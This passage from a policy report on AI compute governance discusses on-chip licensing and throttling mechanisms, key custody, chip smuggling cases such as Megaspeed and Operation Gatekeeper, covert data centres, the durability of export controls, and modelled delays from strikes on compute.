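If a single component on the chip checks the licence, an attacker has to defeat only that component. Petrie instead proposes scattering thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip. Each block checks its own licence and controls a simple but essential part of the chip's work, such as adding numbers or sending data left or right. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them.

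Each block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. An attacker who wanted 10,000 working chips, and had to alter half the blocks on each, would need to make 50 million separate alterations. Most common tools for editing circuits aren't precise enough for features as small as those on a modern AI chip. The chip also contains no secret to steal, because the public key can check licences but can't create them.

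These are calculations about a design, not test results. Ansari thinks 40,000 transistors is a tight budget once engineers add protection against attackers who disturb the chip's voltage or measure its power use. Space doesn't look like the main difficulty, though, since blocks three times the size would take up only 1.5% of the chip. Designers would also have to fit thousands of blocks around the chip's other circuits, and a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work.

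Ansari also describes FlexHEG, a design that puts a guard processor and the AI chip inside one tamper-proof enclosure. The guard processor monitors everything that goes in and out, so it could enforce more detailed rules, such as a cap on training operations. Engineers could concentrate their defences on one enclosure, but that enclosure would be a single point of failure. Nobody has measured how much the design would slow the chip. If the enclosure detected a break-in, it could erase its secrets or blow tiny fuses, which would disable the chip permanently. A false alarm could therefore destroy a chip that costs tens of thousands of dollars, whereas the authority can reverse a mistaken refusal of a licence by issuing a new one.

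### Slower chips and smaller clusters

Hardware could also slow a chip down without stopping it. An AI chip's arithmetic circuits need a constant supply of data, so restricting that supply slows the chip. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Princeton engineers Ma and Forzani (2026) propose three controls on the cache, a fast memory that the whole chip shares, and one on the local memory inside each core.

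They simulated an Nvidia A100, a predecessor of the H100, running the main calculations in a language model. A model first reads the prompt and then writes the answer piece by piece, and the controls affected these two phases very differently. The table gives the results with each resource cut to an eighth, or the delay multiplied by eight. The last column counts the one-bit storage cells each control would add to the chip.

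| Control | Speed lost while reading | Speed lost while writing | Added storage cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache size | 80% | 3% | 5,120 |
| Cache delay | 3% | 80% | 10,680 |
| Cache bandwidth | 66% | 19% | 10,400 |
| Access to local memory | 63% | 17% | None |

An operator would need at least two of the controls to slow both phases severely. The controls have a negligible hardware cost and take effect almost immediately. The slowest took about 80,000 clock cycles to settle. The paper converts this to 50 milliseconds, but at the A100's clock speed it is about 57 microseconds. Six other kinds of program, including graphics and scientific computing, mostly slowed down much less, so a throttled chip would still be useful for other work.

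Nobody has built these controls in silicon, and the simulations covered running a model, not training one. An 80% cut also leaves a fifth of the performance, so an owner with five times as many chips could make up the loss. Ma and Forzani mainly intend throttling for an AI system that might be misbehaving, so that staff can slow it down while they investigate. Throttling could also make licences less disruptive, because a chip whose licence lapsed during an outage could slow down before stopping. But the throttle needs a trusted trigger, for which Ma and Forzani point to cryptographic checks like Petrie's. They also assume that nobody can alter the chip itself.

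Limits on the links between chips have the narrower purpose of stopping an owner from combining many small groups of chips into a large cluster. Under one proposal Ansari describes, a chip would exchange data at full speed only with others in its approved group, and at less than one gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. The owner could still run existing models or do small experiments.

Limiting the speed of communication between chips looks less promising than it once did, because developers have found ways to train models with far less communication. One project's machines exchanged their results only once every 38 minutes, and startups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still small compared with those of the leading developers. Ansari found no study of what speed limit would prevent the largest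 training runs without hindering legitimate scientific computing.

### Firmware or silicon

Engineers could put most of these mechanisms in ordinary software on the server, in firmware (low-level software that runs on the chip) or in the chip's hardware. Each option is harder to bypass than the one before, but takes longer to deploy.

| | Time to deploy | Chips already sold | Later changes | An owner with physical access |
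|---|---|---|---|---|
| Server software | Available now for monitoring | Covered if the owner installs it | Easy | Can remove it, though the missing reports would look suspicious |
| Firmware | Needs engineering but little new research | Covered if the owner accepts an update | The chipmaker can issue signed updates | May have to defeat only one component |
| Silicon | 18 months to 4 years to develop, then about 4 years to spread | Not covered | Need new chips | Has to defeat thousands of blocks on every chip |

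Firmware is the quickest way to add an off-switch. The H100 already checks that its firmware carries Nvidia's signature, and AI Frontiers quotes Petrie, a former Intel firmware engineer, as saying that adding location checks wouldn't be much work. But a smuggler can keep the old firmware. RAND's analysts also warn that the H100's existing protections don't secure the chip against physical attack, because Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers' data separate.

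The protection a chip needs depends on who owns it. Ansari expects a company trying to evade a rule to look for software flaws, which good firmware security can handle. A well-funded criminal group might attack the hardware of selected chips. A state's laboratory could take a chip apart and alter it, but could hardly do this thousands of times. A state could do more damage by planting a weakness during design or manufacture, since every copy of the chip would then have it. To counter this, Petrie proposes taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. Ansari argues that the realistic aim against a state is to make tampering leave evidence that inspectors can find.

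The estimate that chips with an off-switch would take four years to spread may be too long. If the world's compute kept growing 2.6-fold a year and every new chip had an off-switch, chips without one would provide 38% of total compute after one year, 15% after two and 6% after three. But those older chips would still amount to tens of millions of H100-equivalents. Chinese manufacturers would also have little reason to add a switch that the US government could control.

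Ansari's review sorts 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. Those that governments can use today are mostly administrative, such as cloud companies' billing records, electricity monitoring, inspections and export controls. Software location checks and a chip registry need some engineering. On-chip operation counters, proofs of what a training run did, and off-switches that could resist a determined attacker all need years of research. The review classes two ideas as speculative: chips with built-in limits on their links to other chips, and schemes that require several parties to sign before a training run can start.

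The ratings are based on published papers, not tests, and reflect the more cautious view where the papers disagree. According to these ratings, the mechanisms an international treaty would depend on most are the furthest from ready, while the ready ones work best where a government already has authority over the data centre.

### Who should hold the keys

Whoever holds the signing keys decides which chips work. The holder could be the chipmaker, the American government or a group of countries. A thief who copied the keys could issue unlimited licences and make the off-switch useless. If somebody destroyed every copy of the keys, all the chips would stop for good, because the manufacturer builds the public key into the circuit.

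Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places, requiring several parties to cooperate in signing, and using different keys for different batches of chips. Each backup makes a permanent loss less likely but gives thieves another target. Separate keys limit the damage from a theft but give the authority more keys to look after.

Foreign buyers have more reason to worry about abuse by the legitimate holder of the keys. If Washington held them, it could shut down an ally's data centres during a trade dispute by not renewing their licences. Ansari considers this political objection to remote disablement more serious than the technical ones. Nvidia has also campaigned against "backdoors" and "kill switches" in its chips. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill explicitly forbids such mechanisms. But Huizenga's text says only that the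 bill doesn't direct the Commerce Department to require them, which is weaker than forbidding them. In any case, the reply works only for location checks, because a licence that expires is a kill switch.

Supporters of licences need a different answer, and the main one is to share control. FlexHEG's designers suggest that operating licences could require approval from all, or a majority, of a set group of governments. The choice matters because these chips stop working without approval. If five governments all had to sign, any one could turn off everybody's chips by refusing. If only three of the five had to sign, it would take three refusals to shut down a country's chips, but three governments could also keep a developer running even if the other two considered it dangerous. Nobody has built such a system, and Ansari lists basic questions that remain open, including what happens when a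 government doesn't respond.

Buyers would also want proof that the switch does nothing else. Chipmakers could publish the design of the security circuits and let outside experts examine finished chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) proposes putting chip-level checks under an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), partly so that poorer countries would have a say. But the IAEA relies on its members' consent and can't shut down a reactor remotely.

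Buyers who remained unconvinced could turn to Huawei or another supplier whose chips have no American controls. Huizenga's text would let the Commerce Department waive even the tracking requirement if the requirement put American chipmakers at too great a disadvantage against foreign competitors.

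## What does it take to keep limits in force, and how are they evaded?

Almost every AI chip in use today will run for anyone who has it. Limits on compute therefore depend on customs officers, investigators, company compliance staff and the politicians who decide how strictly to enforce them. The best evidence of how well such enforcement works comes from US controls on chip sales to China. Those controls target a whole country, but a single dangerous developer would probably try the same methods of evasion.

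### How chips get through

A Chinese company can't order restricted Nvidia chips directly, so it gets them through an intermediary, often a shell company in a country where the sale is legal. The shell company claims to be the end user and then ships the chips on. Reselling them inside China isn't a crime, and reporters have found dozens of dealers there. Resale prices can be one and a half to two times the manufacturer's, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), but a developer with state backing could afford them.

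Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so Epoch AI estimated the number in two ways. The first used evidence of chips being diverted from legitimate suppliers. Epoch AI added up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had alleged in 2024 and 2025, which came to about 280,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total to account for claims that might be false and chips that might never have arrived, then scaled it up for undetected smuggling. Its central assumption was that investigators notice about a quarter of diverted chips, but it allowed for 10% to 80%. This gave an estimate of 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

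For its second estimate, Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of dealers in China by what each might sell in a year, then added a share for buyers who arrange their own imports. This gave 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The table shows the combined estimate beside two others.

| Estimate | Period | H100-equivalents smuggled | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
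| Epoch AI | 2024 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 2024–2025 | 663,000 | 294,000–1.6 million |

The estimates are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the 2024 figure by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI borrowed some of the same assumptions about dealers. Some of the evidence behind the estimates comes from three Chinese online marketplaces, where CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but CNAS calls the data patchy and probably unreliable.

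Two cases also account for about 90% of the chips on Epoch AI's list of allegations. One involves Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company. In the other, prosecutors accuse employees of the American server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of servers through a front company. The indictment specifies only $510 million of servers that reached China, but it also alleges that most of the front company's orders ended up there.

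Customs records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If smuggled chips explain the whole gap, and cost about what they did in the Supermicro case, around 180,000 H100-equivalents came through Malaysia alone. Customs figures can also disagree for innocent reasons, but C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, also found a consistent pattern of diversion in Chinese government records and trade data. It counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents, and considers its total an underestimate.

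Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of China's compute by the end of 2025. If that is right, and China's compute grows as fast as the world's, at 2.6-fold a year, smuggling put the country about six months ahead of where legal purchases and its own factories would have left it. Across Epoch AI's range, the gain is between three and 11 months. A single developer might do worse than the country as a whole if dealers avoided it because officials were watching it by name, or better if its government gave it first pick of the smuggled chips.

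A developer can also use chips abroad instead of importing them. In March 2025, Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained AI models on Nvidia chips there and planned to take the models home (Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal). Renting chips abroad in this way was generally lawful until the remote-access rule of November 2026, and the smuggling estimates don't include it.

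### Operation Gatekeeper

On 8 December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a smuggling network in an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, had already pleaded guilty to smuggling Nvidia H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, according to Arnold & Porter's *DOJ Announces Shutdown Of Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* (2025).

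The rest of the case consisted of allegations against two other businessmen, who had been charged but not yet tried. One owned a technology company in New York and the other ran an IT company in Virginia. Prosecutors said the network used straw buyers, who order goods on someone else's behalf, to buy the chips inside the United States. Savov reports in *US detains two for allegedly smuggling $160 mn Nvidia AI chips* that warehouse workers then replaced Nvidia's labels with labels for an invented brand, "Sandkyan". The export paperwork allegedly described the chips as generic computer parts and gave a false destination. One of the two men also allegedly helped to stage sham inspections for American officials.

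The straw buyers mattered because a sale between two American companies doesn't need an export licence. The first official check came at the border, and by then the chips had been relabelled with a different name.

The $160 million seems to include many chips that never arrived. Based on the plea deal, Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips as having reached China, which would have cost around $50 million at about $30,000 each. They make up less than 0.3% of Epoch AI's central estimate of smuggling, so investigators would need hundreds of successful cases of this size to account for the whole trade.

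### The Megaspeed affair

The Megaspeed case is much larger and much less settled. The Chinese gaming company 7Road set up Megaspeed in Singapore in 2023, and it soon began buying huge quantities of Nvidia chips (Shilov, in *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*). Nvidia approved Megaspeed as a partner within four days of its creation, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in South-East Asia.

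MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* gives the official timeline. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June, its agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean officials and interviewed Alice Huang, who then ran the company. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no-sell" list that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. On 23 November 2026 the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, its trade blacklist (The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*). The listing cites a risk of diversion, which is a lower standard than proof. The criminal investigation was still open, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

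The main evidence against Megaspeed is that it imported more Nvidia chips than Nvidia found at its sites. It imported at least 136,000, but the servers and racks Nvidia catalogued were equivalent to about 86,000. The other 50,000 could have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or somewhere Nvidia didn't look, and Epoch AI allows that none may have been smuggled. Nvidia said in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*.

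The New York Times also alleges that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, kept receiving large shipments of Nvidia chips for eight months after the no-sell listing, and that these chips then went to China. Nvidia replies that it had the Commerce Department's permission to supply Megaspeed (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). The newspaper further alleges that Speedmatrix ran chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. *Speedmatrix Among Three Malaysian Firms Added To US Trade Blacklist* reports that the data centre's owner calls this speculation. If the allegation is true, Alibaba used those chips without smuggling them.

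In November 2026 Bloomberg found firmer evidence that some of Nvidia's best chips had reached China. Loan documents listed a rack of 72 Blackwell chips at a Shanghai data centre linked to Alice Huang. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that built the rack, traced it to a Malaysian customer that had received it in late 2025 (The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*). Gigabyte says the customer is not one of the seven blacklisted companies, according to Newsbricks' *Gigabyte AI Server With 72 Nvidia Chips Found in China* (2026). Nobody has publicly established who took the rack to Shanghai, and Bloomberg had no evidence that Megaspeed did.

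The case became a political scandal because Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had an affair with Alice Huang (no relation), who some US officials suspect worked for Chinese intelligence. Investigators have reached no conclusion, and China calls the claim groundless. On 1 December Jensen Huang told two House committees that he didn't believe the relationship had compromised national security. According to a Democrat who was present, he also acknowledged that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, but did not specifically say they were Nvidia's (WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026)).

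Even if Megaspeed turns out to be innocent, its case shows how slow enforcement can be. The government took about two years to move from suspicion to blacklisting, and by then the company had imported $4.6 billion of hardware. The blacklisting covers only new supplies to named companies, and new companies are easy to set up. The Standard's *Megaspeed* reports that the registered address of Megaspeed's Thai company was a two-desk office in a coworking space.

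American officials also depend on other governments. Malaysia has told its data centres to follow the new US rules, but admits it has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips (The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026)). Even so, its customs officers stopped at least five illicit shipments in 2026.

### Could a developer hide a data centre?

A developer that gets hold of chips still has to run them somewhere, and the more power they need, the harder they generally are to hide. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, was running an estimated 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips on a little over 200 megawatts, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). That is about 2 kilowatts per chip, and each chip does the work of about two and a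 half H100s, which need around 1.4 kilowatts each, including their share of the server and cooling.

The table applies these figures to groups of different sizes. The last column shows how long each group, running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, would take to perform 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in President Biden's 2023 order.

| H100-equivalents | Power using H100s | Power using GB200s | Time to 10^26 operations |
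|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 22 kilowatts | 13 kilowatts | 500 years |
| 750 | 1 megawatt | 0.6 megawatts | 11 years |
| 10,000 | 14 megawatts | 8 megawatts | 10 months |
| 100,000 | 140 megawatts | 80 megawatts | 1 month |

Sixteen H100s use about as much electricity as 18 American homes, which is normal for a commercial building. Ten thousand use as much as 12,000 homes. The electricity company would know about a customer of that size, though it might think it was supplying a factory. A developer could generate its own power, but would then need a gas pipeline or regular deliveries of fuel.

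Nearly all of this electricity turns into heat, which the operator has to remove. At a large site, satellites can photograph the rows of fans or cooling towers, and infrared images may show the warm exhaust. A site that gives off only one megawatt of heat is much harder to tell apart from an ordinary industrial building.

Outsiders have time to notice a large data centre while it is being built. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a major American data centre takes about 24 months from project approval to running chips, although the first phase at Abilene took only 13. A developer that moved into an old factory with a good grid connection would give much less warning.

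Purchase records can reveal what is inside a building. At the Shanghai site, two companies had used Nvidia servers as collateral for loans, so descriptions of the hardware appeared in official filings. Bloomberg looked up one serial number in a public warranty database and identified the rack's maker. Reuters found up to $270 million of AI equipment in central bank records of loans to companies linked to Alice Huang, much of it at the same site. A customs document from May 2025 described an $11 million shipment as "storage chassis", but the product code was for servers and each unit cost $264,108, far too much for a chassis. The construction plans called for more processing power per unit of energy than Chinese chips could easily provide.

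The Shanghai data centre was publicly known, and local media described it as designed for as many as 800,000 servers. The presence of some American chips inside was secret, and it came out because companies wanted to borrow money. A government running a covert project could pay for the servers itself and keep the paperwork classified.

As a rough guide, a group with a few hundred H100-equivalents could escape notice almost anywhere. A single GB300 rack, about the size of a very large fridge, provides nearly 200. A few thousand could probably sit unnoticed in a commercial data centre or a factory unless someone informed on the owner. Hiding ten thousand would be risky if the country's government was looking for them, but feasible if it was helping. A developer with 100,000 in one building could not hide it and would have to lie about its purpose. Alternatively, it could divide the chips among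 several small sites, though this makes training a single model harder.

### What it costs to keep going

It is hard to isolate what the government spends on enforcement, because the investigators, customs officers and intelligence staff who work on chips also do other work. Their published results are modest for a trade worth billions of dollars. The Commerce and Justice departments say they have charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office (dpa-AFX's *US Govt. Confirms Investigating Megaspeed Over Chip Exports*). They also report an eighteen-fold increase in export-control fines compared with the Biden administration.

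Inspections have to be repeated because each one shows only where the chips are that day. When a broker placed a $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company, Nvidia sent its own staff to check the installation because the order was so large. Epoch AI still lists those 2,400 chips among alleged diversions.

Private companies do much of the checking. Gigabyte already required customers to promise in writing not to divert its servers, and after the Shanghai discovery it said it would look more closely at who owned them. Since the November rule, Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause shipments of AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia. If so, honest customers there are waiting for chips because regulators can't easily tell them apart from smugglers.

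Lost sales look like the largest cost. China imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20 chips between their launch in 2024 and their restriction in April 2025. Jensen Huang has complained that a Chinese AI market worth $50 billion is effectively closed to American companies (Head Topics' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang urges Congress to allow some chip sales* (2026)). He has an obvious interest in a large figure, and the true loss is smaller while chips are scarce, because Nvidia can refuse a Chinese order and use most of the same manufacturing capacity for another customer. The Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) points out that the H200 competes with newer chips for the same memory, packaging and factory time, and estimates that every H200 made for China would deprive American customers of 1.7 times as much computing power in newer chips.

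This will change if supply catches up with demand, and the ban will then cost Nvidia sales. Huang argues that Chinese chipmakers, protected from American competition, will improve faster and eventually win customers elsewhere.

Delaying or idling data centres also costs money. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a 100-megawatt American data centre with a twelve-year life. In their model, opening a year late costs about $550 million, or 5.5% of the data centre's total value of roughly $10 billion, and opening three months late costs $178 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, less than the one-year delay.

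That figure comes from modelling ordinary commercial delays, such as waiting for a grid connection, and it would be a mistake to use it for a shutdown. A data centre that opens late earns most of its revenue later, and it usually hasn't yet paid for its chips, which arrive near the end of construction. An operator forced to switch off a working data centre has already bought chips that are losing value every month. The same paper puts initial revenue from a 100-megawatt site at nearly $200 million a month, so a year's shutdown could cost more than $2 billion in sales.

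Suppose the US government ordered cloud companies to withdraw half of the compute OpenAI had at the end of 2025. That would be about 870,000 H100-equivalents, which would fill seven such sites if they were all GB200s and bring in around $1.4 billion a month. While chips are scarce, the cloud companies could quickly rent them to other customers, so restricting one developer needn't leave much capacity idle. An international halt to large training runs would leave far more idle, because every developer would face the limit at once and the chips would have to be put to other uses.

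### How long the political will lasts

All these costs create a constituency for relaxing the controls. US policy since January 2025 shows how quickly the government's position can change.

| Date | Decision | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which would limit chip exports to most countries | Tighter |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires a licence to sell the H20 to China | Tighter |
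| May 2025 | It drops the Diffusion Rule just before companies have to comply | Looser |
| July 2025 | It lets H20 sales resume | Looser |
| September 2025 | It extends the blacklist to companies at least half owned by listed ones | Tighter |
| November 2025 | It suspends that extension for a year | Looser |
| December 2025 to January 2026 | It allows sales of the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers | Looser |
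| November 2026 | It restricts remote access and blacklists Megaspeed | Tighter |

Buyers responded to these changes, sometimes before they took effect. In March 2025, with the Diffusion Rule due in May, Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion, more than four times as much as a year earlier (Tom's Hardware). Some of that was probably stockpiling. During the three months when the H20 was off limits, smugglers reportedly moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China.

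President Trump's decision to allow H200 chips into China undercut the government's own prosecutors. He announced it on the day the Justice Department revealed Operation Gatekeeper, a smuggling case in which the contraband included H200s. The Institute for Progress estimated that the resulting rule could allow up to a million chips into China, with about four times the computing power of the chips Chinese factories could produce in 2026.

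That hasn't happened, mainly because the Chinese government restricted the purchases. The United States granted some licences, but Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China. China had also restricted imports of the H20 after the United States allowed them again. For much of 2026, Chinese policy did more than American policy to keep these chips out of China, and the Chinese government could reverse that policy whenever it wanted the chips.

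Diplomacy explains some of the US policy reversals. The Commerce Department added no names to its blacklist between October 2025 and the Megaspeed listing 13 months later. According to The Business Times, officials had flagged more than 100 companies as security risks, including the AI developer DeepSeek, but the administration held off listing them to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

The administration is also divided. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly complained that the Commerce Department had been slow to list Megaspeed. The New York Times alleges that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick tried to weaken the limits on chip sales (Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*). According to BIS, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the November rule, not the Commerce Department.

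For now, the political mood favours enforcement. When Huang appeared before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, its leading Republican and Democrat both said that national security had been put at risk (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But the two parties agreed only after a scandal, and the next trade negotiation could end that agreement.

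A developer can take advantage of inconsistent limits because chips last for years. If it can buy freely for six months, it keeps those chips when a strict rule takes effect in the seventh. A moderate limit that stays in place for five years could therefore hold it back more than a severe one that governments keep suspending.

### Could the controls outlast their purpose?

Making the limits permanent would prevent these gaps, but it would give somebody lasting power over a resource that much of the economy depends on. A government could use the same power to deny compute to a newspaper, an opposition party or a smaller country. Its officials would need to know who was using chips and what for. If an authoritarian leader inherited this system, or a democratic one abused it, opponents might never get the tools they needed to compete.

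Supporters of tight controls often compare AI chips to uranium. Critics reply that nuclear inspectors can confirm that a power station makes only electricity without watching the people who use it. AI chips do many kinds of work, so inspectors have to look much more closely at the users to rule out dangerous uses.

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic who writes about this in a personal capacity, wants governments to be able to slow AI down but takes the danger seriously. Domestic regulation worries him less. An AI regulator could approve models without controlling them, just as the US aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building any. Companies could still compete and keep their secrets from one another.

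Carlsmith thinks this arrangement would be hard to reproduce between rival countries. An international regulator would need to see how a new American model worked before approving it, and the US government would expect any Chinese staff to pass on what they saw. That pushes governments towards a single shared project, or towards letting one country become powerful enough to impose limits on everyone else. Both would concentrate control of the most advanced AI. He is particularly wary of the second, even if the dominant country is a democracy.

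He also worries that democracies would give up their lead to authoritarian states, either by restraining only themselves or by sharing their methods. He thinks stopping secret research into better algorithms would take frightening levels of surveillance.

Whether these dangers are worth accepting depends on what the delay achieves. Carlsmith considers a pause that works perfectly and has no side effects. He assumes that in an average year people have a 0.75% chance of dying and humanity has a 0.1% chance of a non-AI existential catastrophe, and that safe superintelligence would eliminate both risks. Another year's delay is then worthwhile if it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve that yearly reduction for a few years, but perhaps not for decades.

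He also thinks a large coalition could probably hold back the most dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling compute, but he doubts it could do so for decades. On his account, then, the first few years of control are both the most useful and the easiest to enforce, which supports a temporary regime much better than a permanent one.

Defenders of restraint have two main replies. The first is that AI development without limits could also concentrate power, in whichever company or government gets furthest ahead. A slower pace would give legislatures and courts time to adapt, and countries that don't fear misaligned AI might still join an agreement to stop a rival from gaining military supremacy. This is a good answer to the assumption that doing nothing is safe for democracy, but it doesn't make the controls any safer.

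The second reply is that governments can design the regime to limit abuse. They could divide oversight among independent bodies, require transparency, and include sunset clauses, under which the powers expire unless legislators renew them. American chip restrictions have repeatedly lapsed or given way to trade policy, which gives some support to the idea that controls needn't become entrenched. But those restrictions cost a powerful American company money, and it lobbied against them. The largest companies might instead support limits on small domestic developers, because such limits could keep new competitors out.

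Sunset clauses can also help a dangerous developer wait out the controls. If the powers will expire in three years, the developer knows how long it may have to wait, and its suppliers know when they might be able to sell to it again. Legislators could instead set no final end date and require fresh evidence of danger at each renewal. They would then have to rely on the agencies that run the controls for much of that evidence, unless independent inspectors could collect their own.

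## How long would a one-off destructive intervention delay a developer, and at what risk?

A government that expects its controls to lapse might prefer a seizure, a cyberattack or a missile strike, because no later government has to renew it. The delay depends mainly on how quickly the developer can replace what it lost.

### Shutdown, sabotage and attack

The mildest option is a legal order, which can work within days. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most powerful AI model in the world, on a Tuesday in June 2026, and it was offline by Friday. *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) attributes this to a private letter from BIS that restricted foreign access to the model. A worry about a jailbreak (a way round the model's safeguards) and a phone call from Amazon's chief executive apparently prompted the letter.

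That order affected only a product, and Anthropic kept its chips and the model's weights. A government could go further and take over a data centre with a court order, or tell the cloud company to switch the machines off. If a judge later found that officials had made a mistake, the officials could return everything in working order. But a government can take these steps only where it has legal authority or where a friendly government will act for it.

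Cyber sabotage can reach a developer in another country, and the attacker may be able to deny responsibility. The damage ranges from lost work, which the developer can restore from a copy, to broken machines, which it has to replace. An attack usually reveals the weakness it exploited, so the same attack seldom works twice.

A military attack destroys buildings and may kill the people in them. An attack on a nuclear-armed state could start a war that does far more harm than the delay prevents.

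| | Who can do it | Reversible? | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful seizure or shutdown | A government with authority over the company or the site | Yes, if the chips stay intact | Lawsuits and lobbying |
| Cyber sabotage | Mainly states with strong intelligence services | Partly | Tighter security, cyberattacks in return, possibly force |
| Military attack | States whose forces can reach the site | No | Retaliation, possibly war |

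### What a model of strikes found

A quantitative model from 2026 estimates how long the destruction of compute would hold up the United States or China on the way to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The calculation has four steps:

1. Set a target for the "effective compute" that a given level of ability requires. Effective compute counts better methods as well as more chips, so a method that halves the operations needed doubles the effective compute.
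2. Project how much compute each country will have, using a forecast of world growth and Epoch AI's data on existing sites. China has about 14% of the world's compute at the start and 9% by the date of the attack, on the assumption that other governments partly close off its imports, smuggling and rental.
3. Project how fast methods will improve, using work by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. This depends on compute too, because researchers need chips for experiments.
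4. Remove the compute that the attack destroys, run the projection again and measure how much later the country reaches the target.

The modeller tried three levels of attack.

| Level | What the attacker destroys | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal | Either the largest data centres or chip production | Losing 50–90% of existing compute changes little. Losing chip production causes a peak delay nearly ten times as long, but only early on |
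| Medium | Both | The peak delay is not much longer, but later attacks work better than they would at the minimal level |
| Maximal | Both, and then 90% of new compute every month | A much longer delay |

In the model, none of these attacks delayed superintelligence by more than three years when carried out in the last year of development. Across all the timings, the modeller suggests a delay of very roughly one to five years. The maximal level is really a continuing control enforced by bombing, not a one-off intervention.

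Destroying 90% of a country's AI chips would achieve so little because most of the chips it will have in two years' time don't exist yet. The table below uses a simpler calculation than the strike model. It assumes that the country's compute would otherwise have grown 2.6-fold a year, the recent world rate, and that any new chips arrive on schedule.

| Attack | Share of planned compute after one year | After two years |
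|---|---|---|
| Destroy 50% of existing compute | 81% | 93% |
| Destroy 90% of existing compute | 65% | 87% |
| Stop all new chips, leave existing ones alone | 38% | 15% |
| Destroy 90% and stop all new chips | 4% | 1% |

A country that lost 90% of its compute could recover in about eight months if it had somewhere to install the new chips, but it would probably take longer. A large American data centre takes one to two years to build, so many of the new chips would go unused if the attacker had also destroyed the sites meant for them.

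Stopping chip production works best before the developer has installed the compute it needs. Production is also slow to recover, because few firms make advanced chips. But the evidence that would persuade a government to act so drastically, such as a model with alarming abilities, is likely to appear late, when the developer may already have most of the chips it needs. The attacker would then have to target those chips directly, which the modeller expects would mean striking several dozen sites in the territory of a nuclear power.

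### What the survivors can do

An attacked government could also take the surviving chips and give them to its best developer. The modeller assumes that the government hands over nine-tenths of them in the month of the attack and nine-tenths of all later chips, and that the developer stops serving customers and uses all its compute for research. These steps nearly cancel the delay from a medium attack. After an attack on chip production alone, the leading developer could end up with more compute than it would have had without the attack.

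Rough figures for the end of 2025 show how that could happen. About 10 million H100-equivalents were probably running in the United States. OpenAI used 1.74 million, about half of them for research. If an attack had destroyed 80% of the American total, 2 million would have survived. Nine-tenths of those is 1.8 million, about twice what OpenAI had been using for research. The attacker would have had to destroy about 90% of the total to leave OpenAI's research with less compute than before.

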